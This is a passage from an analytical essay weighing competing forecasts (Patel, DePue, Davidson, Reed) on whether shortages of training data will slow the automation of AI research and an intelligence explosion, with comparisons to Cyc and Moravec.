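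Even in June, Patel thought the gap might not matter much commercially. If a developer spends $100 million teaching a model a skill and then sells a billion sessions that use it, the teaching costs ten cents a session. In February, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had similarly regarded the difference between human and machine learning as an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. But this argument about cost works only for tasks that many customers share. Patel thought many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

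### Why Patel changed his forecast

Five months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to advance much faster, though he still thought that models lacked basic learning abilities. He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

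The main reason was that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, despite little evidence that it could ask deep new questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this problem-solving ability is even more useful in AI research, because developers mainly want to know whether a new training method works and don't need a theory of why. Automated researchers might therefore find a more efficient way to learn while still being inefficient learners themselves.

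Cindy Wu objected on X that someone first has to define what counts as progress, and that this takes data and carefully built environments. She accused Patel of assuming that AI would simply automate that work. Patel's reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), lists measures of general ability that researchers could use without experts in each field. One is how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. Another is whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

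Patel accepts that data is a large part of AI progress. But in November he said that most of the improvement in public training text came from better filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without subject expertise. In June he had described something very different, with hundreds of experts for each skill. The accounts differ partly because he was discussing reinforcement learning and specialist demonstrations in June, and pre-training text in November.

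### Better filtering or more experts

The evidence for Patel's claim about filtering comes from his study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, then tested the models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so developers could get one without the other.

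The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers had far larger collections and were training programs to predict which pages would help a model most. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, observed that automated researchers could make many such improvements by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever worked best. If so, progress on this kind of data depends more on computing power for experiments than on experts, and a shortage of good data is partly due to a shortage of computing power.

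The study comes closest to measuring whether, as Davidson believes, better data produced much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. But its largest training runs used 10^19 operations, one fifty-millionth of the estimated number for Grok 4. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection probably helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from poorer text too. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't show up in tests on small models.

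The result is evidence about the quality of data but little evidence about its coverage, because filtering can't supply records that nobody made. Patel and Han point out that there is also a limit to how much developers can filter a fixed collection of existing text.

OpenAI's figures are evidence that a shortage of text has not stopped pre-training from improving. The company published the loss of 13 of its models on code kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart.

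We would expect a long flat stretch if developers had run short of good text, although a shortage of chips for larger runs could also cause one. Either way, OpenAI found a way to make pre-training improve quickly again. The published figures don't show how much compute, methods and new data each contributed. The test set was also small and consisted of OpenAI's own code. Since programming has better data than almost any other field, faster progress there is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

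### Skills that take practice

A stronger form of the coverage argument is that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues this in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He thinks it applies even to AI research, which should be the easiest field for an AI company to record. Good researchers know which experiments are worth running, how to coordinate dozens of projects and how to operate a computing cluster the size of a small city. They learned most of this by doing it and have written little of it down.

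Even a more efficient learner would need data to learn from. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that becoming good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. It also expresses doubt that simulations can fill the gap, partly because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. By contrast, a program can check a proof without being able to produce one.

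As an example, Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that this would take months before training could begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would then need more time to learn how to use such recordings. He expects delays like these to stretch a rapid takeoff in AI by several years.

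Peter McIntyre, the head of Trajectory Labs, describes a similar problem in an existing business. His company builds RL environments, including some that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Only people who are very good at such attacks can design realistic ones, and few are available to hire. McIntyre also thinks plain recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods, which is a problem for Davidson's 1,000 people with cameras. His company gains if customers believe good environments are hard to make, but a shortage of experts also limits what it can sell. He acknowledges that the situation could eventually change.

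Self-driving cars are the usual example of how slowly AI learns from practice in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out that self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of trial and correction but have taken decades, because developers can't safely let cars crash repeatedly. This is good evidence that practice takes time when mistakes are dangerous, but the argument applies much less to law or accounting, where an AI can practise on copies of old cases.

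### A method that learns from less

Davidson accepts that today's methods would need huge amounts of data to automate the whole economy, but he expects AI companies to replace those methods first. In his scenario, AI becomes as good as people at AI research, then improves AI software very rapidly inside a data centre, finding a learning method at least as efficient as a person's in the process. Only after that does it learn most other jobs, from about as much data as a human trainee gets.

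Davidson argues that a training method developed on computer tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory, even if a network trained on those tasks would not. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Researchers built the transformer to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people can study string theory with brains that evolved among hunters.

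These examples are good evidence that learning methods carry over between fields, but weaker evidence that such a method would need little data in each one. The transformer, for example, still needed a lot of data in new fields. Davidson suggests testing for this in advance by developing a method on mathematics and programming, then seeing how quickly it learns very different digital tasks, such as a complicated online game, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. If it learned all of these from few examples, it would probably do well at many office jobs too.

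He sees several ways to reach such a method. He is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning. He is more hopeful about in-context learning, in which a trained model learns a skill from material in its prompt without changing its parameters. This already takes far fewer examples than training, and GPT-6 Astra's high score in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 fits his view. However, a model can't yet spend months learning a whole profession this way, as a person can.

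Reed doubts that automated researchers will be good at finding fundamentally new methods, because they will have had little practice at it. A reader of Davidson's essay argued that if AI must learn about as efficiently as people before it can greatly speed up its own improvement, it can't rely on that speedup to become an efficient learner. Davidson answers that AI can match human researchers by other means, since it works fast, runs in many copies, and has read a great deal about how current systems work. The results in mathematics support him, because AI surpassed the best mathematicians on some problems without learning as efficiently as they do.

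### What Davidson concedes

Davidson expects shortages of data to slow an intelligence explosion. His largest concession is that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, on which the rest of his argument depends. Developers have plenty of program code but few records of good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to improve mainly the skills it trains, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job.

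Davidson also expects data quality to become harder to improve above the human level. Today a developer can pay an expert to demonstrate a task, or have a model rebuild software that people have already written. Nobody can demonstrate work better than the best expert's, so AI would have to produce its own examples by thinking for a long time, which would take a lot of compute. He thinks this is possible because people can often set and grade problems they could not solve.

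New techniques create a further problem, which he calls the paradigm tax. Models work well with the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few papers by the inventor to train on, and it will not learn much from them. AI might then do worse at research that uses its own invention than at research that uses the old method, until it has generated enough examples of the new one.

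Davidson argues that these constraints would slow every step of progress by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. If the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months without them, and the next step one month, then a 50% slowdown would make the steps take six months and six weeks. The second would still be much faster. The argument assumes a similar slowdown at each step, but in this example progress would stop accelerating only if the second step took six times as long as it would without the constraints. That could happen if every new technique took AI further from anything people had written about, but Davidson gives good reasons to expect a smaller effect.

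Overall, Davidson would be surprised if shortages of data more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion. If it would otherwise take a year, he expects a delay of at most another year, compared with Reed's figure of several years. Neither figure comes from a measurement. Davidson discussed the question again in Forethought's November podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) and still thought that data would not stop an explosion.

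### The requirement, the supply and what follows

The forecasts in this dispute make different assumptions about how much data AI needs, who can supply it and whether ability will follow.

| | Requirement | Supply | What has to be true for ability to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePue | As much per skill as today's methods use | Developers can buy it, at over $100 billion a year | Better coverage works in other fields as it did in programming |
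| Patel, June 2026 | As much per skill as today's methods use | Available for common tasks | The job seldom involves unfamiliar problems |
| Reed | Unknown, and includes practice nobody has recorded | Takes months or years to create | Developers learn how to use the new data |
| Davidson | About what a person needs, or less | A few months of recordings | Automated researchers find a much better learning method |

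Nobody has measured how much data human-level AI requires. DePue and Patel inferred it from the amount current models use, which is a reasonable guide to the next few years but a poor guide to what is possible. Davidson used the amount people learn from instead. Human learning proves that some method can work with that little data, but it is no guide to when researchers will find one.

Developers can buy some of the data they need. They can pay for recordings of common work and license private archives if the owners agree. But they can't quickly buy the results of experiments that nobody has run, and offering more money to the few people who are best at attacking AI systems won't produce many more of them soon.

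DePue forecasts spending on data but doesn't estimate how much data an automated economy would need. If spending grows from $7 billion to $100 billion a year, the supply of data may grow about fourteenfold, but nobody can calculate when there will be enough without knowing how much is needed. His essay therefore makes a strong case that developers will want much more data, but a weaker case that data will determine when human-level AI arrives.

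On sufficiency, DePue's premise has the better record so far. Developers have repeatedly improved a model at a skill by giving it more and better data, at least where they could grade the results. Davidson's premise has less direct support, because no AI has yet found a learning method as efficient as a person's. But in the experiments with scarce text, fairly simple changes improved data efficiency several-fold, so current methods leave room for improvement.

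### Comparison with Cyc and with Moravec

DePue's plan resembles Cyc. Lenat also thought machines lacked knowledge that people seldom write down, and that a large, organized effort could supply it. Both plans face Feigenbaum's knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Lenat's estimate of how much was required rose as the work went on, and DePue's could too if occupations have more unusual cases than anyone expected.

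The comparison with Cyc is limited, because Cyc's staff had to turn each fact into a logical statement that fitted with the rest, whereas a model can learn from messy and even contradictory examples. Developers also find out within weeks whether new data has improved a model, and customers pay for the improvement, while Cyc's backers waited decades for an ability that never came. Developers now spend as much on outside data every ten or eleven days as Cyc cost in forty years.

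Davidson's argument has more in common with the second half of Lenat's plan. Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning for itself once people had given it enough knowledge, and Davidson expects AI trained on a vast amount of human work to discover how to learn from much less. Cyc shows that a system can have all the knowledge its designers asked for and still not begin learning for itself. But today's systems are in a far better position, because they already learn from ordinary text and do a good deal of AI research.

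Davidson is also like Moravec in using nature as proof that something is possible. Moravec argued that faster computers would help people find the right programs by letting them test more ideas, and Davidson expects huge numbers of automated researchers to do the same for learning methods. McCarthy's objection to Moravec applies here too, since a lot of searching doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the right idea. But Moravec's later dates held up well, which is some evidence that researchers tend to find the methods when they can run many more experiments.

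People who forecast from the supply of data can't extrapolate prices, which was the strongest part of Moravec's method. Computing became cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, and a chip can run any program, whereas data for one occupation is of little use in another and an hour of a surgeon's time doesn't fall in price at that rate. However, Moravec's forecasts benefited from text that appeared online for unrelated reasons. AI agents that work inside companies could likewise produce detailed records of office work as a by-product, although many suppliers now promise never to train on customers' data.

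### Results that would count against each side

The coverage argument would be seriously weakened if AI became good at an occupation for which developers had collected hardly any data. Erdil has made predictions that come close to testing this. He doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, but *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game in Steam's large online shop by 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by then. An AI that mastered an unfamiliar game in about as many hours as a person would be strong evidence against a lasting gap in sample efficiency. If the AI needed millions of practice games first, its success would also be consistent with Patel's June essay.

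DePue's claim about accounting would also fail if developers gave a model as many accounting records and practice tasks as it had for programming, and it remained much worse at accounting. Data coverage would then not have been the main problem, and the difficulty of grading accounting work would be a more likely explanation.

Davidson's view would look much weaker if AI took over most AI research but new skills still required as much data a year or two later. He counts AI as having taken over when a company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He also predicts that after a rapid explosion, AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within about a year. A learning method that did well on a wide range of digital tasks but then needed many years of recordings for each real job would count against his central argument about such methods.

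Reed's position is harder to refute because he predicts delay without saying exactly how much. The clearest evidence against him would be an AI that ran a complicated operation such as a chip factory after only weeks of observation.

Spending on data will be a less useful test than it seems, because spending still far below $100 billion in 2030 could mean either that AI has learned to do without the data or that progress has been too disappointing to justify buying it. A better measure would be how many examples AI needs to learn each new skill, and whether that number is falling. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman point out that AI companies hold the evidence that would settle these questions, and discuss the case for making it public.
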